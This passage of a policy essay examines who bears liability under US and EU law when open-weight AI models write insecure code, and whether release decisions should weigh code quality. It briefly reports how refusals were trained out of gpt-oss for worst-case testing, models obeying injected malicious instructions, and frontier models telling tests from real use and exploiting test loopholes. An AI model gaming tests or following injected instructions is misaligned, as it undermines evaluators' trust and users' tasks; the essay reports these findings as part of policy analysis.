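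The second objection is that volunteers may stop publishing if, unlike Alibaba, they can't afford to defend a lawsuit. Choi describes how widely companies rely on volunteers. A single unpaid maintainer looked after XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, when attackers gained control of the project and planted a backdoor in 2024. Another volunteer noticed it just in time. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI from liability, even though openness may increase misuse.

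Food donation gives this worry some support. Congress acted partly because Walmart had refused to donate food for fear of liability, yet a 2006 study that Choi cites found no documented lawsuit against a food donor before or after the law passed. So even an unlikely lawsuit can deter gifts. The fear might be greater for models, because insurers have no record of claims to base prices on. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, warns that mistaken jury verdicts could make liability insurance unobtainable for AI companies, and that the richest could survive this but their smaller competitors might not.

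Choi replies that the world has too much poor code and too few skilled people maintaining it, so discouraging careless amateurs could be an improvement. That argument is harder to make for models, because a hobbyist's compressed copy may be the only version that runs on a freelancer's laptop, and its flaws may be no worse than the original's. The reply works better against the idea that large open-weight developers are volunteers. Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's release of Llama as a strategic bet and note that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. Wu's exemption would not cover many such releases, because most developers keep their training data private and have commercial aims.

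The third objection is that contracts allocate risk better than tort law does. A host could charge more for security-tested models that come with a warranty, which Apache 2.0 expressly allows. Musser argues that software developers in general should owe duties only to people with whom they have a contract or something close to one, much as a lawyer owes duties to a client. Otherwise, one mistake in widely used software could produce claims from everyone it harmed. Musser mentions the 2017 NotPetya attack and the 2024 outage that followed a faulty CrowdStrike update, each of which caused losses of roughly $10 billion.

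Most American proposals for software liability would cover only flaws that an attacker can exploit. Musser thinks this is the wrong limit because it would spare CrowdStrike, which cut corners, but expose to liability the small Ukrainian company that could hardly have stopped a state-backed attack from spreading NotPetya through its accounting software. It would also encourage developers to rush out patches that fix minor vulnerabilities but break other things. A model's developer could make the same mistake by reducing security flaws at the expense of working code.

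Musser's rule would let the shop owner sue the freelancer for something like malpractice, and might let the freelancer sue a tool maker they had paid. Nobody could sue the developer of a free download, because Musser defines open-source software as software whose users have no such relationship with its developer. The customers could seek compensation only from the shop. Tort law normally exists to protect strangers like them, so the contract argument works well for the shop owner's losses but poorly for theirs.

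The main drawback of Musser's rule is therefore that it leaves the security externality uncorrected. Its main advantage is that a small developer could estimate the most it might lose. A fixed limit on damages might protect developers from ruin without barring every stranger's claim, though a low limit would weaken developers' incentive to take care.

### What Congress and the states have done

Making software companies liable had official support a few years ago. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, recommended that whoever assembles a finished software product should be liable when attackers exploit known flaws that it has not patched. In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration promised to work with Congress on a liability law and to stop powerful software companies from disclaiming all responsibility by contract. The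 strategy expressly exempted open-source developers from responsibility when their components end up in commercial products. Applied to AI, this approach would probably have favoured claims against the tool maker over claims against the developer of a free model.

No such federal law followed, and in June 2025 President Trump rescinded or narrowed parts of Biden's executive orders on cybersecurity. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* observes that attempts to pass statutes making software developers generally liable have mostly failed in the United States, but that tort law applies without a new statute. According to Choi, a 2024 review of the literature on software liability found no article that supported extending liability to open-source developers. But Choi rejects special treatment for open generative AI, as does Atkinson (2025) in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*.

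Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the original developer, the start-up that tuned the model and the freelancer. But the law creates no new duty of care, and defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. The web shop's customers would still have trouble recovering economic losses.

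The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue AI developers in federal court under rules based on product liability. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The American Law Institute has been working on principles of civil liability for AI since October 2024, and judges may well consult them in the first case about insecure code written by a model.

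## European product liability and cybersecurity law

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union who suffer harm from defective software can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, and suppliers can't use a licence to remove that right. The web shop's customers would gain little, because the rules don't cover leaked passwords or money lost to fraud. The rules matter more when insecure code destroys private files, damages property or injures someone. Even then, the victim has a much clearer claim against whoever supplied the finished software than against the developer of the model that wrote the code.

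### Software as a product

The product liability rules come from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. An EU directive takes effect through laws that each member state passes. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", so neither directive covered products placed on the market that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December.

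Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. The recitals, which explain the articles but can't override them, add that software counts whether it is on a device or in the cloud, and give AI systems as an example. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account. A developer can't avoid liability just by warning users that the model may write insecure code.

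Other articles remove obstacles that the customers would face in an American court. A manufacturer owes the victim just as much even if an attacker also contributed to the damage. Neither contracts nor national laws can limit what it owes, so an "as is" clause has no effect on these claims. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative, which would help if a Chinese developer has either. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can demand the full amount from any of them.

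Manufacturers keep some defences, such as proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to prove for insecure code, since inexpensive tests reveal the common flaws.

The old directive still governs anything placed on the market before 9 December, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software. Every model in the studies described earlier came out before that date. It is unclear whether a new download of old weights counts as a new product, but a program that the freelancer writes with those weights and delivers in January 2027 clearly does.

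### What the shop's customers could recover

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. The table shows how that list applies to several possible results of a break-in.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's address and password leak | No | The rules protect data from destruction and corruption, not disclosure |
| A customer loses 2,000 euros to fraud | No | The loss is purely financial |
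| The attacker deletes a customer's private photos, and no backup exists | Yes | Private data |
| A customer's garage burns down | Yes | Private property |
| The attacker deletes the shop's order records | No | Business data |
| The shop loses sales | No | The loss is purely financial |
| The owner's own laptop, used at work and at home, is ruined | Yes | Property counts unless its use is exclusively professional |

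The directive's text settles the first two rows. Recital 20 distinguishes data leaks from the destruction of data, and recital 24 rules out claims based only on financial loss or a breach of privacy. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), by a group of legal scholars, interprets the directive the same way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents will be liable for harm to people but not for the money an agent loses.

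The customers would have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which the directive does not affect. It lets them claim compensation from the shop for financial and emotional harm if the shop failed to protect their data properly. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was adequate, and that fear of misuse can itself count as harm. The shop owner then bears the loss and can seek to recover it only under her contract with the freelancer.

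If the attacker had deleted customers' photos instead, the customers could sue the freelancer. The freelancer developed the shop's software and supplied it as part of a business, which makes the freelancer its manufacturer. The owner, however, uses the software to provide a service, and the directive doesn't cover services. In the European Law Institute's comparison, a car is a product when a taxi passenger sues the carmaker, but the taxi company provides a service.

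An owner who prompted the model herself might lose that protection. The definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and the Court of Justice once held a hospital operator potentially liable for a defective fluid it had made for its own patients. The European Law Institute thinks the same reasoning could apply to software, but is unsure about cases where the software and the service are closely intertwined.

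### When only the model's output is in the product

Suppose the freelancer also writes an app that controls chargers for electric bicycles. The model's code accepts new settings without properly checking their digital signature. An attacker sends false settings, and a battery catches fire in a customer's garage. The directive covers this damage, and the customer can sue the freelancer. She can also sue the shop if it put its own name on the app. Whether she can sue the model's developer depends on how the directive is interpreted.

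The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product. Article 4 defines a component as any item "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product". A model that an app consulted while running would fit this definition, and MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of an AI model that helps to drive a car. But the charger app contains only code that the model wrote earlier, and it would still run without the model. The model therefore seems more like a lathe used to make a bicycle's axle than a part of the bicycle.

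A model's developer does not become an app's manufacturer just because the app contains code the model wrote. Recital 13 of the EU's Product Liability Directive treats "the mere source code of software" as information, and the law firm Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) takes this to exclude source code from the directive's definition of a product. On that reading, a freelancer who builds an app with the model's code receives information from the model and turns it into software.

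The customer's better route is to treat the model itself as a defective product. The directive protects anyone harmed by a defective product, including people who never bought or used it. In a footnote, the European Law Institute discusses a similar case, in which an AI chatbot writes firmware that damages the device it runs on. To decide whether the chatbot is a product or a service, the Institute would ask who chose the tool, decided when to run it, wrote the prompts and checked the results. The freelancer does all of these things with a coding assistant, so the assistant is software supplied to a user rather than a service its maker performs.

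She would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the fire. The European Law Institute points out that some errors in software are unavoidable, so a harmful result doesn't prove a defect. Under Article 7, the existence of a better model doesn't prove one either. As in a negligence case, a claim would be strongest for a flaw that most models avoid. National law determines what happens when a person's decision, such as the freelancer's choice to use the code, comes between the software and the harm.

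The tool maker is easier to hold liable than the model's developer. The model is clearly a component of the coding assistant, and a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it builds into its product. Under Recital 15, this applies even when the component is free software whose developer is exempt. A tool maker that sells an assistant built on a university's free model would therefore be liable for the model's defects, while the university would not.

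### Proof without a label

Under European law, the customer can sue the freelancer without knowing which model wrote the code, whereas under American law she could hardly choose a defendant without knowing that. She only has to point to the flaw in the finished app. If her claim is plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the freelancer to hand over relevant evidence, including any record of the model used. Freelancers have good reason to keep that record, because one who pays compensation can try to recover it from others who are liable.

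Article 10 also makes her case easier to prove. The court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions. Once she has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

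These presumptions don't identify which of several models wrote the code. The European Law Institute notes that the directive leaves cases with several possible causes to national law, which varies widely.

### Whether downloadable weights are exempt

Article 2 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive exempts "free and open-source software" developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A court applying this exemption to an open-weight model would have to decide whether weights are software, whether the licence counts as free and open-source, and whether the release is commercial.

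The European Parliament and Council did not define software, a deliberate choice according to the European Law Institute. Weights could reasonably be considered mere information, like an e-book, because they are only numbers and do nothing until another program loads them. Recital 13 mentions AI systems, which the EU's AI Act distinguishes from models. inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes systems as applications built on a model, and concludes that the model itself includes its weights.

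The argument that weights are software seems stronger. Recital 13 describes software as something that can cause damage "through its execution", and people download weights to run them rather than read them. If weights were only information, a developer could avoid liability by offering them separately from the program that loads them. The European Law Institute doesn't discuss weights, but it makes a similar distinction for AI output. It treats a site that displays someone else's mistyped recipe for a skin remedy as passing on information, but an AI system that composes a dangerous recipe as causing harm through its own functions. No court has yet decided either question under the directive.

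Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. The MIT and Apache licences grant these permissions. But a court might decide that a model's "source" includes its training data and code, which most developers keep private. Llama's licence and the RAIL licences fit the description less well because they ban some uses. A company could therefore lose the exemption because of a clause meant to prevent misuse.

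Under Article 4 of the Product Liability Directive, software counts as made available on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a compressed copy of Llama for free is therefore outside the directive, whatever the licence says.

Most cases will depend on whether the release is commercial. A release is commercial if the company charges for it or demands personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. Posting software in an open repository does not by itself make the release commercial. A company that gives away weights and sells access to a hosted version falls between these examples. Recital 26 supports treating its release as commercial, because it covers free products whose supply has "an economic or business character", such as those given away in a sponsoring campaign. Free weights that attract customers to a paid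 service look similar. The AI Act's recitals also count selling related services as a way of making money from an open model, though a court need not read the two laws alike. The company could reply that the download is complete without the paid service and that many users will never buy anything.

Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian business owner who builds apps with Claude Code, describes facing a small version of this problem in *Neue Produkthaftung*, and thinks the exemption probably would not cover a free tool offered on a company website. The table extends the same reasoning to models, on the assumption that weights are software.

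| Release | Likely position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| University posts weights under Apache 2.0 and sells nothing | Outside the directive | Text |
| Hobbyist posts a compressed Llama model for nothing | Outside the directive | Text |
| Company posts weights under MIT and sells hosting | Probably covered | Interpretation |
| Company posts weights under a restrictive licence and sells hosting | Probably covered, with one argument fewer for the company | Interpretation |
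| Company sells access to the same model on its servers | Covered | Text, though the line between software and services is unsettled |

### Tuned copies and missing fixes

A start-up that tunes Alibaba's model and sells the result under its own name is also a manufacturer. Someone who substantially modifies another company's product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they didn't change. But fine-tuning can change every weight, so the start-up may not be able to point to an unchanged part and would probably have to rely on security tests from before and after the tuning. Alibaba would want these tests too, because the original manufacturer has a defence if the defect probably arose after it released the product.

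Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to supply a security update while the product remains within their control. That plainly includes a hosted model. The text is harder to apply to downloaded weights, because a developer can't change the copy on the freelancer's laptop but can always post a corrected version, and control includes the *ability* to supply an update. Recital 51 exempts manufacturers when they can't control whether an update is installed, for instance because the owner ignores it. A developer that posts a fix should therefore be in a stronger position than one that knows of the defect and does nothing.

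### The Cyber Resilience Act

The directive compensates people after harm occurs. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state, requires manufacturers to prevent it. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. By then, a manufacturer must:

1. assess the product's security risks and design it to address them;
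2. sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
3. check third-party components, including free ones, with due care;
4. fix vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years.

The duty to report attacks already applies. It began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The duty also covers products already on the market.

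The charger app falls under the Act, and the freelancer would have to meet these duties whether a person or a model wrote the code. The shop's website probably falls outside it, because the recitals exclude websites that don't support the functions of a product. The search box would therefore be outside the law that seems best suited to it, although privacy law still requires the shop to protect its customers' data.

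The Act would also cover a coding assistant that people install, but mainly for the assistant's own security. A model's tendency to write code open to injection attacks is not obviously a vulnerability in the model, since the attacker exploits the shop, not the model. A tool maker could therefore comply even if its well-protected assistant writes unsafe programs, unless authorities give the duty to check components a broad interpretation.

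Lighter rules apply to *open-source software stewards*, organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in projects it helps to develop, but it can't be fined for breaches. These duties also start in December 2027. A foundation that maintained an open model might qualify as a steward if weights count as free software. A company that releases weights commercially would be a manufacturer.

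The Act also makes claims under the directive easier to prove. If the charger app violates one of the Act's safety requirements, and that requirement exists to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume that the app was defective.

### Open models under the AI Act

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, including those that write code, since August 2025. Developers normally have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights and details of the architecture under a free licence is exempt from the first two duties. A tool maker that chooses an open model therefore has no right to the information about capabilities and limits, which might mention insecure code.

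Open models lose this exemption if they pose *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread along the supply chain, and significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to areas such as public safety. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

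By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

which is about a fourteenth of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would exceed it more than threefold. Small open models invented package names far more often than large ones in the 2026 tests, so the strictest duties miss the models that did worst.

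The same flaw copied into thousands of shops would arguably be a risk that spreads along the supply chain, but it wouldn't be specific to the most capable models, since weaker ones write it too. The EU's 2025 code of practice for developers of the most capable models lists four risks to assess in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack entry covers how a model could help an attacker, not the flaws it leaves in an honest user's code.

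### What remains with national law

Customers who lose only money have to rely on national law, because neither the directive nor the AI Act gives them a right to compensation. French law fairly readily allows claims for financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law mostly doesn't unless there was a contract.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about some AI systems and let courts presume a causal link in certain cases. It would not have created a new right to recover financial losses. Fernandez (2023), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wanted the directive to cover both commercial and non-commercial open-source AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

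The European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new rules, and one compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the Act is of little help to the shop's customers, because it regulates developers without giving victims a right to compensation.

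National parliaments are also late with the product liability directive. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, that had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a justice ministry draft, and its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. At least four countries have therefore finished, and others may have done so during the autumn.

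The directive allows member states few departures from its text, but some differences are emerging. Finland won't let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden also plan to ease the burden of proof even when a claimant's difficulties are not "excessive". Reed Smith thinks this may conflict with the directive.

In a country that misses the deadline, a victim can't use the directive directly against a private company. The courts must interpret existing law consistently with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Until Austria passes its implementing law, a customer in Vienna whose garage burns down could have a harder case than one in Munich, even if the same model wrote the same code for both chargers.

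## Whether release decisions should count code quality

Developers and governments have judged open-weight releases mainly by what an attacker could do with the model. They have put less emphasis on the security of the code it writes for honest users, even though Meta published a test for this in 2023. Developers should probably have to run such a test and publish the results, since testing costs little. Withholding a model because it scores badly is much harder to justify, because the people who wanted it might turn to a worse one.

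### A test, a release and a proposed ban

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's test, which uses a detector with 189 rules covering 50 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The researchers first ran the detector over open-source projects to find insecure lines. For some prompts, they gave the model being tested the ten lines before an insecure one and asked it to continue. For others, they gave it an instruction that a language model had written from the insecure passage. They then used the detector to check the new code for insecure practices.

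Meta tested seven models, some its own and some OpenAI's, for harm from both honest use and misuse. The models wrote insecure code in 30% of the coding tests on average, and they complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks.

In tests by Bhatt and colleagues, the better coding models wrote more insecure code. The researchers suspected that such models learn insecure practices more thoroughly from their training data. The way the study measured quality may also explain part of the pattern, because it scored code by its resemblance to the original program. The original was insecure, so copying its flaw could raise a model's quality score and lower its security score.

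*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that Meta had published two more versions by August 2024, which kept the old tests and added new kinds. In April 2024, Meta released Code Shield alongside Llama 3 to catch insecure code before it reaches the user. Tool makers could therefore measure the flaws and remove some of them. But Bhatt and colleagues present the test as a guide for improving models during development, a weaker role than a condition of release.

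OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 followed an assessment of a different danger. Developers had usually checked whether an open model refuses harmful requests, but an attacker can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and then to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking exercises. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

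Overall, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its high-risk threshold. In biology, it scored slightly higher than other open models on some tests, but the comparison probably exaggerates its lead because the team did not give those models the same hostile training. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after release. The same reasoning applies to a tendency to write insecure code, which a developer can't correct in copies that people already have. Wallace and colleagues studied only attackers, but outside researchers have since measured part of the harm from insecure code. In Improta and colleagues' tests, the smaller gpt-oss model's C functions drew security warnings about as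 often as human-written ones.

The most recent American proposal concerns who may use models that are already public. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by its chair and the chair of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, both Republicans. The foreword compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. That equipment spread because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a 5-billion-dollar programme to replace it. One of the report's five findings is that the models' security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

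Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says that the 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the chairs would allow a narrow waiver for federal use, and that the report cites research on models writing less secure code after politically sensitive prompts. Code quality is therefore part of the chairs' argument, but their proposed rule would sort models by country, regardless of code quality.

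Such a rule is also hard to enforce. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The chairs therefore also want an "AI bill of materials" listing for buyers the models behind a product. A narrower ban has already been in place since October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

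Government evaluators have also used "security" to mean a model's resistance to malicious instructions. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (CADE, *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*). Its best-known security result was that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). Someone who runs an agent needs to know that, but a model could resist every such instruction and still write a search box that is open to injection attacks.

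Public rankings give developers little reason to fill the gap. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that coding leaderboards rank models mainly by whether their code works. They want developers to report security scores alongside functional ones, and to compare each new version of a model with its predecessor on every type of weakness.

### Marginal risk and honest use

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival models follows an approach that has shaped the debate since 2024. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, published a report assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add to that from closed models and other existing technology. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended that the government keep gathering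 evidence so it could act if the risk grew. Its definition of marginal risk does not require the model's user to intend harm.

Kapoor and colleagues had turned the same idea into a six-step procedure for assessing misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a report on a meeting at Columbia University, lists the steps.

Applied to the web shop's search box, the steps would look roughly like this:

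1. Specify the threat. An attacker exploits a flaw that an honest user put online.
2. Assess the risk without the open model. Closed models, older open models and human programmers all write the same flaw sometimes.
3. Assess the existing defences. Review, scanners and safer libraries stop some of the flaws.
4. Estimate the marginal risk by subtracting the loss without the release from the loss with it.
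5. Judge how hard the extra risk is to defend against. A scanner can spot a familiar injection flaw more easily than a missing login check.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as what people would have used instead.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the procedure with misuse in mind, but none of its steps requires a malicious user, so it can also cover honest use.

Later work by Tse and colleagues extends this approach. They complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. They add that a single comparison at release can't determine how much harm a model will do later, and propose set triggers for repeating the comparison. For insecure code, an obvious trigger would be an improvement in the alternatives. Suppose 100,000 people a year use an open model with a flaw rate of 20%, and the alternatives are no better, so the marginal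 harm is zero. Two years later the alternatives' flaw rate has fallen to 10%, but just as many people still use the old model. At an expected loss of 500 dollars per flaw, as in the earlier web shop example, the old model now adds 5 million dollars a year in expected losses.

Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for releases that are more capable than the best closed models. This makes sense for misuse, since a model that doesn't make attackers more capable adds little risk. For insecure code, it can direct attention to the wrong models because a scheme triggered by capability, like the AI Act's computing threshold, would examine small open models least.

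Comparing a model with the alternatives also gives little information about the total risk. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, and not just by how far they trail American ones. For insecure code, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would change total losses. A tool maker deciding how much to spend on scanning needs to know the total itself, because a scanner can also prevent losses that would have occurred without the release.

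### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

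Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 signatories in early August. The letter argues that open weights let organisations use cheap, specialised models for everyday work and save the most capable ones for hard problems. It accepts that developers lose control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that openness may make AI safer because many outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

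Experience with insecure code partly supports this. Outsiders who could run the weights produced much of the evidence on flaws in open models, and Hirundo tried to train one flaw out of Qwen3-Coder, though a fix helps only the people who adopt it.

The signatories have commercial interests at stake. Hugging Face distributes models, and Snyk, Sonar and Socket sell tools that check code. A law requiring hosts to test models would cost Hugging Face money, while a law requiring tool makers to scan code would bring customers to Snyk, Sonar and Socket.

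Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, and some critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement Anthropic published. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and says testing should decide the matter.

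Neither the letter nor the statement mentions flawed code written for honest users. Amodei's alignment tests might catch a model that sabotages code for certain customers, but one that writes code pasting a visitor's text into a database command would probably pass. Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The models that most often invent package names would then not be tested.

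Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that a government should be able to block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He expressly excludes "ordinary product failure" from the first condition. The web shop's losses in the earlier example are far below that threshold. The worst case had 300 break-ins at 50,000 dollars each, and it would take 200,000 to match the roughly 10 billion dollars that the NotPetya attack cost.

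Buytaert still thinks developers have some responsibility for lesser harms. He would give each party duties over what it controls, including testing for developers, checking a file's origin and integrity for distributors, and safe deployment for product builders. A security test before release would fit among the developer's duties without giving anyone the power to stop the release.

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models, and the text states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The administration has not published the framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that even what it covered was uncertain.

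### Arguments for and against counting quality

The argument for counting code quality is that the shop's customers bear much of the loss but can't prevent it, while the developer can measure the flaw rate once for everybody. Release is also the developer's last chance to lower that rate for a freelancer who downloads the weights and never updates them. A security test costs roughly 75 dollars in queries, which a company can afford if it can prepare for an attacker with millions to spend.

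But people who can't get a model will usually find another way to build their shops. DoorDash told the House committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models elsewhere almost immediately, although replacing one model inside a larger system might take six months. If switching is that easy, withholding a model changes the number of flaws only by the difference between what it would have produced and what its replacement produces. The replacement could be a closed model, an older open one or the freelancer's own code, all of which have flaws. This is a good objection to withholding models but not to testing them, since nobody can estimate the difference without measuring both the model and its replacement.

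The tests also give different results. OpenAI's flagship did far better on cross-site scripting in CWEval than in Veracode's tests. If a government set a pass mark, its choice of test would partly determine which models passed. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing a new model with its predecessor on the same test, which shows whether any type of flaw has become more common. If scores were published, developers would still be tempted to train on the test's tasks, so an evaluator would have to keep some of them private. Even that may not be enough, because Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

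Another reason to doubt the value of testing before release is that checking the code afterwards is cheap. A scanner works on code from any model, including models released years ago, and its maker can update it. This is a strong reason to spend money on scanners, but they miss many flaws. Meta's detector found 79% of the insecure code in a hand-checked sample, but the prompts for that sample came from code the detector had already flagged, so they favoured flaws it could already detect. In the SecurityEval study, CodeQL seems to have caught only about a quarter of the flaws that people found by hand.

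False alarms also matter, because a freelancer who sees many of them may start to ignore every warning. Meta's detector was right 96% of the time when it flagged code. If 30% of the sample was insecure, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the safe code. At that rate, almost half of its warnings would be false in ordinary code, where perhaps 2% is insecure.

Finally, a small model that runs on a laptop costs almost nothing to use and keeps a client's data on the machine. Customers also gain from shops that would otherwise not exist, and most of those shops are probably worth more than the losses they can be expected to cause. These benefits justify releasing small models, but not keeping quiet about their flaws. If anything, a freelancer has more need to know about those flaws when no host or tool maker is checking the code.

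A testing duty could still burden hobbyists who upload compressed copies, so limiting it to widely used models would help. The number of uses multiplies everything else in the loss formula, so a threshold based on downloads would suit this harm better than one based on computing power, even though downloads are a rough measure of use.

### Five policies compared

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer is about to release a coding model that people would use to build 100,000 web shops a year, 25% of them with a flaw. A better closed model would leave flaws in 15% of the shops, and an older open model in 30%. As before, the expected loss per flaw is 500 dollars. Releasing the model without conditions would therefore lead to expected losses of 12.5 million dollars a year.

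The marginal-harm formula can compare each policy with that unconditional release:

$$M = N f s e H - 12.5 \text{ million dollars}$$

The table gives two results for each policy, one if its main assumption holds and one if it fails. A negative result means the policy reduces the loss. The checker catches half of the flaws in the code it scans. The purchasing ban applies to a separate group of 2,000 sensitive projects, where each flaw carries an expected loss of 5,000 dollars. Its results are relative to that group's loss of 2.5 million dollars.

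| Policy | Main assumption | Marginal harm (million dollars) | If it fails | Marginal harm (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 50% of users move to the closed model, 40% to the older open one, 10% build nothing | −2.75 | 10% move to the closed model, 80% to the older open one, 10% build nothing | +0.25 |
| Publish scores | 10% of users switch to the closed model | −0.5 | Nobody acts on the scores | 0 |
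| Bundle a checker with the weights | 40% of users run it | −2.5 | 10% run it | −0.6 |
| Make hosts and coding tools check code | 80% of shops are covered | −5.0 | 20% are covered | −1.25 |
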